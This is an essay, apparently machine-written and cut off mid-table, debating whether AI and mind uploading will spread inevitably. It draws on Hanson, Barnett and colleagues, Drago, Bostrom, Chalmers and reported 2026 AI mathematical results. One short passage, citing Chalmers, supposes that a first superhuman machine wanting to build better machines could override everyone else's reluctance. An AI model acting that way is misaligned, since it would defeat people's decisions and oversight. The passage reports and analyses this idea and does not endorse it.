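# Is the Spread of Machine Intelligence Inevitable, or a Matter of Choice?

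## What the dispute over inevitability is about

Mind uploading is a proposed technology that would copy the structure of a person's brain into a computer, so that the resulting program behaves as the person did. Nobody can do this with a human being yet. If someone learns how, but most people want nothing to do with it, will uploading take over anyway?

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) thought that uploads, which are human minds copied into computers, would probably spread even if most people were reluctant. An upload could do paid work and make copies of itself that did paid work too, so "even a few such uploads" who were happy to multiply would transform a whole trade "if not forcibly prevented". Other writers think that laws, customs and customers decide which technologies spread, and that a society that does not want uploads need not have them. The same disagreement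 appears in current arguments about AI that replaces human workers.

To call a technology inevitable is to claim that it will be developed and widely used whatever people now choose. In the strong form of the claim, its timing and design don't depend on those choices either.

### Uploads, machine minds and applications

Researchers mostly call uploading "whole brain emulation". *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (Sandberg, 2013) describes the basic idea as scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that, on suitable hardware, it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Hanson compared this to moving a program from one kind of computer to another, which a programmer who knows the language can do without understanding the program. Uploading would therefore need good models of the brain's small parts, such as cells or the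 synapses that connect them, and a map of how they join up, but no theory of intelligence.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it matches a brain's outputs by any means, and an emulation only if it produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Its example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could copy the writer's style and opinions, but if someone asked it about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The distinction matters for any argument about the spread of machine intelligence, because software that imitates a dead parent could become common even if nobody had emulated a parent's brain.

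By that definition, human uploading is a long way off. Zanichelli and colleagues found that no method had yet recorded single electrical spikes from more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. Work on insects has gone further. In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a software replica of a fruit fly's 139,255 neurons driving a simulated body, which walks and grooms its antennae. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the replica cannot form memories because it lacks rules for changing its own connections. A Stanford initiative plans to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes open questions about its usefulness and feasibility.

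A machine mind is an uploaded or artificial system that people treat as having a mind of its own. The definition is based on how people treat the system because they may continue to disagree about whether it feels anything. Hanson expected some people to doubt that an upload felt anything and many others to believe that it did, since it would act exactly as if it felt.

Two more terms separate what a technology can do from what people do with it. A capability is a general ability, such as holding a fluent conversation. An application is a particular use of that ability, such as a tutoring program, a telephone help line or an AI companion. Spread is the move from a working technology to wide use, and it can differ between applications. A country could welcome AI tutors and outlaw AI companions, even though the same model runs both.

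### Four claims that share a word

Someone who calls a technology inevitable may mean that people can build it, that someone will build it, that it will come into wide use, or that it will take one particular form. Each claim is stronger than the one before, and people often treat an argument for a weaker claim as if it supported a stronger one.

Uploading makes the gaps easy to see. It might be physically possible, yet every laboratory able to attempt it might decline or run out of money. A laboratory might succeed with a single volunteer, but uploading might then remain rare, like travel on Concorde, the supersonic airliner that carried paying passengers for 27 years while nearly everyone else kept flying on slower planes. Or uploads might become common, but only as archives that families consult a few times a year, with no jobs and no power to copy themselves. Hanson's forecast holds only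 if all four claims are true, including the claim about form, which is that uploads will be workers who can multiply.

Experts give these claims different odds when asked about them separately. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people, including AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters, about "digital minds", meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median answers were 90% that such minds are possible in principle, 73% that one will ever be created, and 65% that this will happen by 2100. Dividing the second median by the first roughly suggests that, if digital minds are possible, a typical respondent saw about a one in five chance that none would ever exist. The reasons respondents gave included an earlier catastrophe, regulation, and a deliberate decision not to create one.

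Respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey also rated brain simulations as the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience, but expected the first digital minds to be AI systems produced by machine learning. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably has too many people who find digital minds plausible or important, so the exact percentages deserve limited trust.

### Determinism and social construction

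An older argument about technology in general lies behind these claims. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel, in *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society*, breaks technological determinism into two assumptions: that technology follows its own laws, with little or no room for human choice, and that it determines how society changes. Jacques Ellul and Martin Heidegger, two of the best-known philosophers in this tradition, dreaded this process, but people who expect technology to bring progress often make the same assumptions. Van de Poel also finds determinism in everyday remarks such as "new technologies will eventually be used anyway".

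In October 2025 the US senator Bernie Sanders released a video lecture that treated AI's transformation of the economy as something everyone agrees is coming, but he insisted that a 32-hour working week and higher taxes on the wealthy could change who gains from it. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) uses the lecture to illustrate a split between the public and the universities, in which nearly every influential American who speaks about AI presents it as a force acting on society from outside, while most academic specialists believe that society shapes its technologies.

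The social construction of technology, a model associated with the sociologist Wiebe Bijker, is the sharpest version of the specialists' view. In this model, different social groups interpret the same device differently. Each interpretation suggests its own path of further development, and the technology follows whichever interpretation becomes dominant, so no single path is set in advance. Van de Poel finds it odd that the model has no independent place for what is technically feasible at a given moment.

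Van de Poel also describes an intermediate position, co-evolution, in which technology and society shape each other and some technologies become very hard to change for partly social reasons, such as money already invested, institutions and entrenched power. This leads to a dilemma that David Collingridge formulated in 1980. While a technology is young, people could still redirect it, but they don't know enough about its effects to decide how. By the time they do, too much depends on the technology to change it easily. If Collingridge was right, whether a technology is open to choice may depend on how long it has been in use.

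The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in 2015 that determinists and constructivists can both be right, because their claims hold at different scales. Choice is easy to see in a single design over a few decades, but across whole societies the results converge over centuries, which Dafoe attributes to economic and military competition. For example, countries chose different voltages, plugs and grid owners, and many of those differences survive, but no rich country chose to do without electricity.

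Part of the dispute disappears once the scale is clear. A historian can think nothing could have stopped electrification and still accept another historian's account of how a particular city came to own its power station. The rest is harder to resolve because people disagree about which scale their own worry belongs to. For example, each society might choose for itself whether uploads own themselves or belong to a company, much as countries chose different plug shapes. Or competition might push every society towards the same answer.

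### Delay and prevention

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that societies can delay a technology, but write that bans and barriers "will only delay the inevitable". They deny that any society can permanently forgo a technology that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.

Delaying a machine is very different from preventing it, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance that someone builds a certain machine. Someone is then practically certain to build it eventually, but there is about a 36% chance that nobody has after 50 years. If a treaty halves the yearly chance to 1%, the machine is still practically certain to arrive eventually, but the chance of getting through 50 years without it rises to about 60%. For lasting prevention to be possible, the yearly chance has to keep falling,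 and fast enough. If it is 2% for the first 20 years, 1% for the next 20, and keeps halving every 20 years after that, there is about a 45% chance that nobody ever builds the machine.

So a person can believe that a technology is bound to come and also that present decisions greatly affect who will live with it. Caviola and Saad asked their respondents about a delay of this kind, a moratorium on digital minds until 2040. Opinion was mixed, leaning slightly towards thinking it a good idea. Some supporters wanted the time to prepare.

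Nothing that happens can refute a claim with no time limit. If the technology has not appeared by 2050, or by 2150, a believer can reply that it has not appeared *yet*. Barnett and colleagues come close to this when they discuss human cloning, which they concede "appears to be a genuine counterexample". By their reckoning, cloning a person has been feasible for about a human generation, and the world has not developed it. They answer that cloning would need many decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a meaningful competitive advantage, so one generation of abstention is little evidence against their view. They may be right about cloning, but they do not state how long an abstention would have to last to count as evidence against them. Without such a figure, the example gives little support to either side.

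The remedy is to attach a date and define in advance what counts as a large advantage. For example, the claim that "any technology that would double a country's output within ten years will be in use somewhere within twenty years of becoming feasible" could turn out false. Barnett and colleagues also claim that humanity will develop technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses. Evidence could count against this claim even without a deadline, at least in principle. A clear case in which policy reversed the order of two inventions would do so.

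Those who believe the spread can be prevented have a similar problem, because no record of restraint proves that people have abandoned a technology for good. A ban that has held for fifty years may collapse the next year. The history of technology can settle smaller questions, such as how long a refusal lasted and what the refusers gave up.

Whether AI can be delayed or prevented does not settle what anyone ought to do about it. In *The inevitability fetish*, the Substack writer jodi7768 observes that people discussing AI conflate three ideas: that nobody can stop it, that nobody should stop it, and that everyone should speed it up. The writer compares AI to death. Everyone dies, but doctors still postpone death, and hardly anyone concludes that people ought to hasten it.

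### Who makes the claim about AI

Barnett and colleagues make about the boldest inevitability claim in current debate. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and they hold that AI able to replace human labour in virtually every job will come whether or not anybody wants it. They think the form of the technology is inevitable too, and expect full substitutes for workers to win out over tools that assist workers. They think people have some choice over the timing, and argue that people should hasten the change because of the wealth and medical advances it would bring. This argument is separate from the inevitability claim, and Mechanize has a commercial interest in it, since the company is recruiting software engineers through the same essay.

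Milder versions are common in the industry. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the *New York Times* in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible." In Obsolete's *Human-level AI is not inevitable*, the journalist Garrison Lovely quotes the remark and rejects it, at least for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all economically valuable work. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes the more political complaint that companies building very large models keep promising that AGI is imminent, and that this promise makes the industry's present course look like the only one available.

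Other critics dispute different parts of the claim. Luke Drago, co-founder of the company Workshop Labs, argues in *Technocalvinism* that the order in which technologies arrive is not fixed. Drago thinks people can achieve differential technological development, which means speeding up protective or preferred technologies relative to dangerous ones. Jan Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, concedes that humanity is "not currently a very coordinated agent" but sees no reason to assume it will stay that way, and thinks a civilisation that acted with intent could choose its route. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, objects to the advice that people must adapt. In Imagining the Digital Future's *The Essays–Chapter 10*, Suchman argues that this advice treats AI as though it lay outside political, economic and democratic decisions about its costs and benefits. A short commentary from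 the Hoover Institution accepts that AI has spread, calling its wide use "already a fact", but holds that people can still choose what uses to design for it.

Several of these critics suspect that believing the spread of machine intelligence is inevitable helps make it happen. Technology and Society offers a precedent from 1939, when Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might soon be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. The letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worked to beat Germany to the bomb, although Germany never made a sustained effort to build one.

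## The case that useful technologies arrive whatever anyone wants

The belief that useful technologies arrive whatever anyone wants can be true even if holding it has bad effects. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil defend it with an argument from the history of invention. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water reaches the valley floor in the end.

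1. Inventions depend on earlier inventions, so no society can develop them in whatever order it likes.
2. Once the earlier inventions exist, the next one follows quickly, and often several people make it independently.
3. Societies that have never met develop similar technologies.
4. A society can hold back from a technology only if a substitute does nearly the same job, or if the gain would be slow to arrive.
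5. AI that replaces human workers has no substitute, and the gain would be quick and enormous.
6. Somebody will therefore build it, and any nation that refuses to adopt AI will fall far behind.

### Inventions that need other inventions

Nobody could have invented the telescope before people could grind lenses, or electric lighting before they could generate electricity. Barnett and colleagues call this network of dependencies the "tech tree", and they think people discover it rather than design it. People can sometimes foresee part of it. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives the example of Emanuel Swedenborg, who observed in 1714 that a heavier-than-air flying machine would need a motor powerful enough for its weight.

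Hardly anyone disputes that some inventions depend on earlier ones, but this does not establish that humanity will develop technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses. Suppose five inventions all need electricity and none of them needs any of the others. Electricity has to come first, but the five can arrive in 120 different orders. Drago makes the same point about weapons, noting that nobody needs a bigger arrow to build a bigger shield. To get from dependence to a fixed order, Barnett and colleagues have to show that people tend to make the same invention next, whatever they want.

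### Inventions made twice

People who make this case cite multiple discovery, in which several people independently invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found that they could make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it, a process smelters still use. The German engineer Hans von Ohain reportedly ran a jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran one in Britain that April. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray submitted nearly identical telephone designs to the US patent office, though Bell's was a full application and Gray's was a caveat, a notice that an inventor intends to seek a patent.

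In the passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, the sociologist of science Robert K. Merton calls such cases "the dominant pattern" and treats discoveries that only one person made as the exceptions that need explaining.

These cases are good evidence that a single inventor rarely makes much difference. If Hall had chosen another career, the world would still have had cheap aluminium at about the same time. The cases are weaker evidence that every useful invention gets made, because a list of multiple discoveries can't include an invention that everyone missed.

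Suppose that an average of two people per generation independently hit on each possible invention, and that the number varies randomly around that average (a Poisson distribution). Then about 59% of possible inventions have two or more inventors, 27% have exactly one, and 14% have none. A historian would find that more than two-thirds of the generation's inventions had more than one inventor, consistent with Merton's thesis, but would have no record of the one in seven possible inventions that nobody made. Most of those would turn up in the next generation if conditions stayed the same. Frequent multiple discovery therefore fits well with the claim that inventions come eventually, but less well with the claim that they come promptly.

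Sandberg calls some technologies "sleeping beauties" because people know of them long before anyone supplies the money or effort to develop them. Long-distance semaphore systems are one example. Charles Babbage conceived a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, but engineers did not finish most of it until 1991, although Sandberg notes that workshops in Babbage's day could probably have made the parts accurately enough.

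Barnett and colleagues cite GPT-4 as a recent example of a technology built soon after it became possible. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train it first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. But the computing power existed because people had chosen to buy it, and Drago lists other choices that led to today's AI. Google published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, when secrecy would have been more profitable. Wealthy donors funded OpenAI as a non-profit without expecting a return. Drago concludes that decisions like these brought general AI decades closer. "Decades" is a guess, but even a much smaller effect would mean that people had some control over when the prerequisites were in place.

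### Wheels without carts

Hall and Héroult worked in the same scientific tradition, and so did Whittle and von Ohain. To show that a shared tradition doesn't fully explain such parallels, Barnett and colleagues turn to societies that had no contact. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their civilisation and Spain's had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet both peoples irrigated and terraced their fields, laid out cities in grids around central plazas, used zero, wove cotton, traded with currency and kept professional armies. Writing appeared on clay in Mesopotamia, papyrus in Egypt, bamboo in China and bark paper in Mesoamerica. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, and compare this to the very similar camera-like eyes that evolved separately in vertebrates and cephalopods (the group that includes squid and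 octopuses).

Drago's counterexample is the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues include among the inventions that distant civilisations made independently. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys. They built raised stone roads, one of which ran almost straight for over sixty miles from the Maya city of Coba. But they had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable draught animals. Drago replies that people can push wheelbarrows and handcarts, and that the Incas loaded cargo onto llamas' backs although llamas can pull carts.

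The llamas prove little, since an animal that can pull a cart on a modern road may still be more useful carrying a pack on a mountain path. The missing wheelbarrow is stronger evidence, because it shows that a society can understand a useful device, have roads to run it on, and still go without it for centuries.

Even so, the case partly supports Barnett and colleagues. Mesoamericans invented the wheel, apparently without outside help, but didn't put it to practical use. This is a problem for anyone who argues that technologies are certain to be widely used because they are often invented independently.

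Drago also mentions technologies that people lost. In the second century BC, Greeks built a complex mechanical device for tracking the heavens, and nobody built anything comparable until at least the fourteenth century AD. The recipe for the Romans' exceptionally durable concrete was lost for nearly two thousand years. A determinist can reply that people recovered both, but such long delays contradict the claim that invention follows quickly once the conditions are right.

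Drago argues that the wheeled traffic in Mexico City today, which someone might cite as evidence of convergence, shows diffusion rather than invention. The technology travelled there from elsewhere, so its presence is no evidence that Mexico would have produced it alone. Spain's side of the comparison has the same weakness, since zero reached Spain from India through Arabic mathematics. Without these borrowings, the comparison between the Old World and the New rests on something close to two independent histories, which differ over the wheel.

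Drago's reply refutes the idea that every society goes through the same stages of technological development, but it gives little hope to people who want to avoid a technology. If technologies spread by contact, a society can end up with one it would never have developed itself, and a single inventor anywhere may be enough to start the spread.

### Substitutes and decisive advantages

Barnett and colleagues accept that societies sometimes hold back from using a technology. They argue that nuclear power was tightly regulated because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams were available instead, whereas nuclear weapons had no substitute and many countries built them. They also cite failed attempts to control printing, machinery exports and encryption. They find human cloning the hardest case, but set it aside because a clone would bring no competitive advantage for many decades.

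Sandberg's simpler explanation for the lack of cloning is that hardly anybody wants it. If that is right, people can go without clones for as long as their tastes stay the same, whereas quick benefits would be enough to make them start cloning if they have refrained only because the benefits are slow to arrive.

Drago's best reply is that no case can count against Barnett and colleagues' theory. Drago notes that they begin by writing that technologies emerge "almost spontaneously" when the conditions are in place, but later claim this only for technologies with quick and overwhelming advantages. Drago thinks they then decide which technologies had such a decisive advantage by looking at which ones people developed early.

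Drago is mostly right but overstates the point, because some of the classifications do not depend on hindsight. Physicists could work out before 1945 that a nuclear bomb would release vastly more energy than a conventional one, and anyone can see that a cloned child would take some twenty years to grow up. But Barnett and colleagues give no rule for classifying a new technology before anyone knows its fate. They do not specify how large an advantage has to be or how close a substitute has to come, so a reader cannot tell whether the wheelbarrow was a decisive advantage that the Aztecs passed up or merely a convenience.

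The availability of substitutes is also only one factor in whether a ban holds. Sandberg reviewed various past restrictions and found that they can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible installations, when few people want it, and when one authority can decide and enforce. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties are involved. None of the bans was fully effective. AI is a mixed case by these standards. Training the largest models takes conspicuous data centres, which would help an enforcer, but many rival developers expect large profits from AI.

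Barnett and colleagues consider AI a clear case because a machine could in principle do any task, so no other technology offers a comparable gain. To show that AI will replace workers instead of merely helping them, they compare giving a human cleaner a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm with building a robot that does the whole job. The cleaner still has to be in the room however good the tools are, but a factory could produce a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once.

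The example assumes that the robot will be as good and as cheap as the cleaner, which is what the two sides disagree about. Barnett and colleagues' rule is that people can easily restrain a technology when a substitute works about as well and costs little more. A human worker with excellent AI tools is a possible substitute for full automation. By their rule, full automation is certain only if people with tools fall well behind machines working alone, and stay behind, in virtually every job.

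Drago thinks they may not fall behind for a long time. Tools for individuals would have more customers than systems for automating firms, so their makers would get feedback sooner and improve the tools faster. Drago also hopes for powerful but narrow programs like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and for models that each serve one person and draw on that person's knowledge. These ideas show that an alternative is conceivable, but not that it would be competitive, and Drago admits there is no guarantee it would work.

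Both sides have a commercial stake in the answer. Mechanize is recruiting engineers to automate work, and Drago's company, Workshop Labs, is building the personal models that Drago recommends. Each company needs investors and engineers to believe that its approach can work. These stakes are a reason to check both arguments carefully, but they do not make either argument wrong.

### Capabilities that nobody has to use

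The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, proposed a more careful version of the inevitability claim, the technological completion conjecture. Under this conjecture, humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology" if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease".

Under this condition, the conjecture does not apply if civilisation collapses or gives up research. Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false even if research continues. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop some capability but never do so.

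Bostrom doubts that people would leave a capability undeveloped forever, because neglected technologies become easier to develop. As instruments and general knowledge improve, a project that once needed a national programme may come to need only a tiny effort. Lasting prevention requires the yearly chance of development to keep falling, but cheaper tools raise it. This argument is most convincing for technologies that a small group could eventually develop with ordinary equipment, and least convincing for those that will always need something huge and visible.

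The conjecture concerns what people will be *able* to do. Bostrom leaves the timing and order of inventions open, and even allows that a rerun of history might have had no Industrial Revolution, only a slow trickle of inventions. People may also have a capability and not use it. If the conjecture is true and research continues, humanity will one day be able to upload minds, assuming that uploading is possible and important enough for the conjecture to cover, but there might then be ten billion uploads or none.

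Sandberg reads the conjecture as denying that early accidents and choices limit a civilisation's technology in the long run. It cannot be literally true, because the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, and nobody will ever build most of them. Sandberg finds this objection uninteresting, because the important question is whether an advanced civilisation could achieve any significant capability that someone in it wanted. That could be one person or a small group, and large populations always contain outliers. Sandberg's practical conclusion is nearly the opposite of Mechanize's. Some possible technologies might be able to end civilisation, which Sandberg considers a good reason to try to prevent the conjecture from coming true.

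In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) asked more directly whether unwillingness could stop advanced AI. He argues that there will be AI as intelligent as an average human, then AI more intelligent than any human, and then AI far beyond that, but he attaches the phrase "absent defeaters" to every step. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent beings. Chalmers assumes that people who can do something will do it if they are motivated enough and circumstances are reasonably favourable, so he identifies two kinds of defeater. Situational defeaters are bad circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources. Motivational defeaters arise when people do not want to go ahead, or when others use law, money or military force to stop them.

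Chalmers thought that if anything stopped advanced AI, it would most likely be people's motivations, though he found it far from obvious that these would stop it. Most people might become disinclined to build it as the prospect drew closer. People might also actively prevent it, but he doubted that they could succeed indefinitely. When he raised the subject at West Point, cadets and staff generally agreed that the US government would not try to prevent advanced AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to create it first.

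Chalmers accepts that a single machine of superhuman intelligence that wanted to build better machines might be enough to overcome everyone else's reluctance, if it were the first of its kind. If it came later, other equally capable systems might keep it under control.

Chalmers therefore treats the willingness to build something as a separate condition from the ability to build it. In the case of the Mesoamerican wheel, people seem to have had the ability but lacked the motive. Barnett and colleagues' claim that AI is different depends on competition always providing the motive.

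### One theorem, two companies

In October 2026 two AI companies refuted the same conjecture within a day of each other, which looks like a new case of multiple discovery. The conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, concerns a type of logic puzzle called 3-SAT. Each puzzle has *n* statements, which may be true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve three of the statements. The task is to determine whether all the conditions can hold at once. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps, so each extra statement doubles the work. The hypothesis was that for every method, the exponent in the worst cases is at least some fixed fraction of *n*. Refuting it required a method whose exponent falls below any fixed fraction of *n* as *n* grows.

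OpenAI announced a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT on 26 October, and Anthropic published one on 27 October. Anthropic writes in a statement accompanying *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, and that OpenAI's model reached a similar result "independently and concurrently". Самойлова also described the two results as independent in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (2026), a news report for the Russian science site N+1.

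Neither company can have copied the other's publication, because Anthropic's model had its algorithm on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI announced anything, and OpenAI made its announcement before Anthropic's paper appeared. But the 16 October date is Anthropic's own, and the dates cannot rule out gossip between researchers. Both methods are deterministic, meaning that they make no random choices, and both count all the solutions to a puzzle instead of finding just one. A leak could explain these similarities, but so could there being only one natural route to the answer.

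A rumour did play a part in another mathematical race a few weeks earlier. In September an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in a finite time. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the company began the effort on 1 September, after its researchers heard that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of mathematical challenges. It then set its new model to work on the rest. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had also been working on Navier–Stokes, and Buckmaster says that news of their result reached OpenAI before its model found the proof. In Scientific American (2026), OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck emphatically denies that the company used their prompt or proofs. Even if he is right, a rumour that others are solving such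 problems can persuade a rival that the search may be worth millions of dollars, so the timing of one discovery can depend on another even when the methods are independent.

Independence is harder to define when both discoverers consult the same AI, as Hall and Héroult could not. *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day*, from UC Santa Barbara, describes a doctoral student and a pair of professors who solved the same problem without knowing of each other. Both sides had heard the problem in a talk at the same institute that month. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* adds that both used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and submitted their papers three hours apart.

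The two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came from different models at rival companies, so they are probably a case of multiple discovery. There may be another. In November, Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was still trying to absorb proofs from both OpenAI and Anthropic of VP ≠ VNP, another major conjecture about the difficulty of computation. Such pairs suggest that neither company is essential to the results, although a race in which each company watches the other would also produce them.

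The October case has limited value for the larger argument. Both companies train similar kinds of model on much of the same published mathematics, so the case doesn't show what would happen in a world that had decided against building such models. The algorithm also wasn't a useful technology. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method simply tries every combination on any puzzle with fewer than 2 to the power of 131,071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a puzzle that large. The case does weaken one of Drago's arguments. Drago defended tools that assist people partly by pointing to the poor quality of AI agents in 2025, and a year later Anthropic's model found its algorithm alone. Proving one theorem is much less than doing a whole job, but it is no longer safe to assume that AI needs a person working with it to do valuable work.

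### "If I don't, someone else will"

If a researcher at OpenAI had objected to the refutation and persuaded the company to drop it, Anthropic would still have released the result a day later. In cases like this, "if I don't, someone else will" is an accurate prediction.

People also often use the claim that a technology will arrive anyway as an excuse for taking part. Even if the claim is true, it excuses them only if someone else would have acted just as soon and just as badly, and if people are responsible only for the difference they make to the outcome.

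Barnett and colleagues think people can choose only between speeding up the automation of work and leaving others to start it. They think full automation is good, so they are not using this prediction to excuse themselves. But an engineer who fears automation cannot use it as an excuse for joining Mechanize. A recruiter who tells the engineer that joining would bring automation sooner cannot consistently add that refusing would change nothing, because refusing would avoid that speedup.

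Drago goes further and argues that believers in inevitability refute themselves by recruiting at all. Drago compares them to Marx, who treated revolution as a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet to start one. This argument fails because Barnett and colleagues think the destination is certain but the date is not, so they can consistently ask for help in getting there sooner. Drago makes a stronger point in asking why they want to. Matthew Barnett had earlier estimated a two in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence level within 100 years. Mechanize answers that people will live well on investments, government support and charity. For anyone who doubts that answer, the case for getting there sooner would have to rest much more on inevitability.

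The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He imagined a hundred villagers, each with a bowl of a hundred beans for lunch. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each steals one villager's lunch. The following week the bandits feel guilty, so each takes just one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has made a noticeable difference to any of them. Glover thought it absurd to let the bandits off on those grounds, and proposed that when individual effects are too small to notice, each person is responsible for a share of the total harm. He treated true thresholds differently, since one more vote changes nothing in an election that one side wins by thousands.

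Most work on AI looks more like the beans example. Suppose 2,000 engineers together make a system arrive two years earlier. Each engineer's average share is a little under nine hours. Nobody would notice nine hours, but these shares add up to the full two years.

If an engineer refuses and the company hires someone almost as good, the company loses less than nine hours. But people who can push AI forward are scarce. Drago mentions that Meta offered a billion dollars for a single researcher, which suggests that such people are hard to replace. So the excuse that someone else would do the work is weaker for the people with the most influence over the technology than for those whose work thousands of others could do.

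Others reject the idea that only outcomes matter. Glover discussed Alexander Solzhenitsyn's remark that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. Someone who agrees can refuse to build a technology even when certain that it will exist anyway. Drago takes a similar view, and compares blaming incentives to claiming that one was only following orders. One can also accept that useful technologies will arrive and conclude that this calls for caution. Quillette's *The Innovation Trap* predicts that powerful technologies will proliferate and says a global ban on AI would probably be unenforceable, but still calls regulation essential if the risks are as great as many experts warn.

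Believing that a technology is inevitable can also help make it so, though only under certain conditions. Two laboratories might both prefer that nobody build some machine, but hate to be left behind if the other builds it. The table gives made-up values for how good each outcome is for one laboratory.

| | The other laboratory holds back | The other laboratory builds |
|---|---|---|
| This laboratory holds back | 10 | 0 |
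| This laboratory builds | 6 | 3 |

Let *p* be the chance this laboratory gives that the other will build. Holding back is worth 10(1 − *p*) on average, and building is worth 6(1 − *p*) + 3*p*, so holding back is better when *p* is below 4/7, or about 57%. If each laboratory puts the chance at 50%, neither builds. If a persuasive essay raises both estimates to 60%, both build, and the essay's prediction comes true because the laboratories believed it.

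If the 6 were a 12, each laboratory would most like to be the only one with the machine. Building would then be better whatever the other did, so beliefs about inevitability would make no difference. Barnett and colleagues in effect claim that the rewards of AI are large enough to put laboratories in this position.

Real developers probably include both kinds. Mechanize's founders want full automation for its own sake, so they would have reason to pursue it even if everyone else stopped. The officers and cadets Chalmers met at West Point reasoned more like the laboratories in the table. They argued against prevention on the grounds that a foreign power would get there first, and they would not have had that argument if they had believed no foreign power would.

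## The case that a few willing people are enough to spread mind uploading

Hanson's argument that uploading would spread assumes that a few people are willing to live as software, that customers will pay for their work, and that governments won't stop them. It doesn't depend on rival laboratories or foreign powers. He first made the argument in 1994 and expanded it into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), where he calls an upload an "em", short for emulation.

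### One lawyer, many copies

Hanson explains the mechanism with the example of a contract lawyer who has already become an upload. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would have all her skills and memories, but the original would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions. Suppose the lawyer doesn't care either way about having a double. Her decision then depends only on whether she thinks the copy could earn enough to find life worth living. If wages are high, she can say yes even if the copy has to borrow the price of a computer to run on, because the copy can repay the loan from her earnings.

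The same reasoning applies to the next copy, and the one after that, until there are so many lawyers that the wage has fallen to the lowest she would accept. This happens even if most other uploads refuse to copy themselves and most human lawyers refuse to become uploads. Hanson concludes that a large fraction of all contract lawyers would be copies of that one upload. In a footnote, he explains that by "a few" willing uploads he means enough that they can't conspire to keep their wages high.

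The same would happen in other trades, since copies could also borrow the money to train for them. Hanson estimates that once companies have scanned 1,000 people and found 1,000 useful ways to tweak their minds, almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of the cost of running an em's computer. Humans could not live on such wages and would have to rely on any investments they had.

Hanson expects the uploads' values to change too, through a kind of natural selection. He mentions the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States who averaged nine children per family for a century. A minority like that could in principle outnumber everyone else, but it would take many generations, and children don't always share their parents' values. An upload's copy is an adult who shares all the original's values and can start work at once. Uploads who find life worth living even when it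 is hard and badly paid would therefore soon outnumber the rest, and lenders would speed this up by looking for them. Hanson expects uploads who copied themselves just for companionship to lose out in the long run to those who did so only when it was profitable.

### Ten volunteers instead of a thousand

Suppose 1,000 people become uploads and the number of uploads doubles every month. After about 23 months there are more than 8 billion uploads, roughly one for every human alive. If only ten people volunteer, 99% fewer, reaching that number takes about 30 months, a delay of less than seven months.

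It hardly matters whether the other 990 people refuse to be uploaded at all or agree to be uploaded but refuse to make copies. In the second case, the ten willing volunteers still have about 41,000 copies after a year, or 98% of all uploads.

The delay is small only because the growth is fast. A hundredfold drop in volunteers adds about 6.6 doublings, whatever the growth rate. The table shows how long uploads would take to pass 8 billion at three growth rates.

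| | Doubling every month | Doubling every year | Growing 6% a year |
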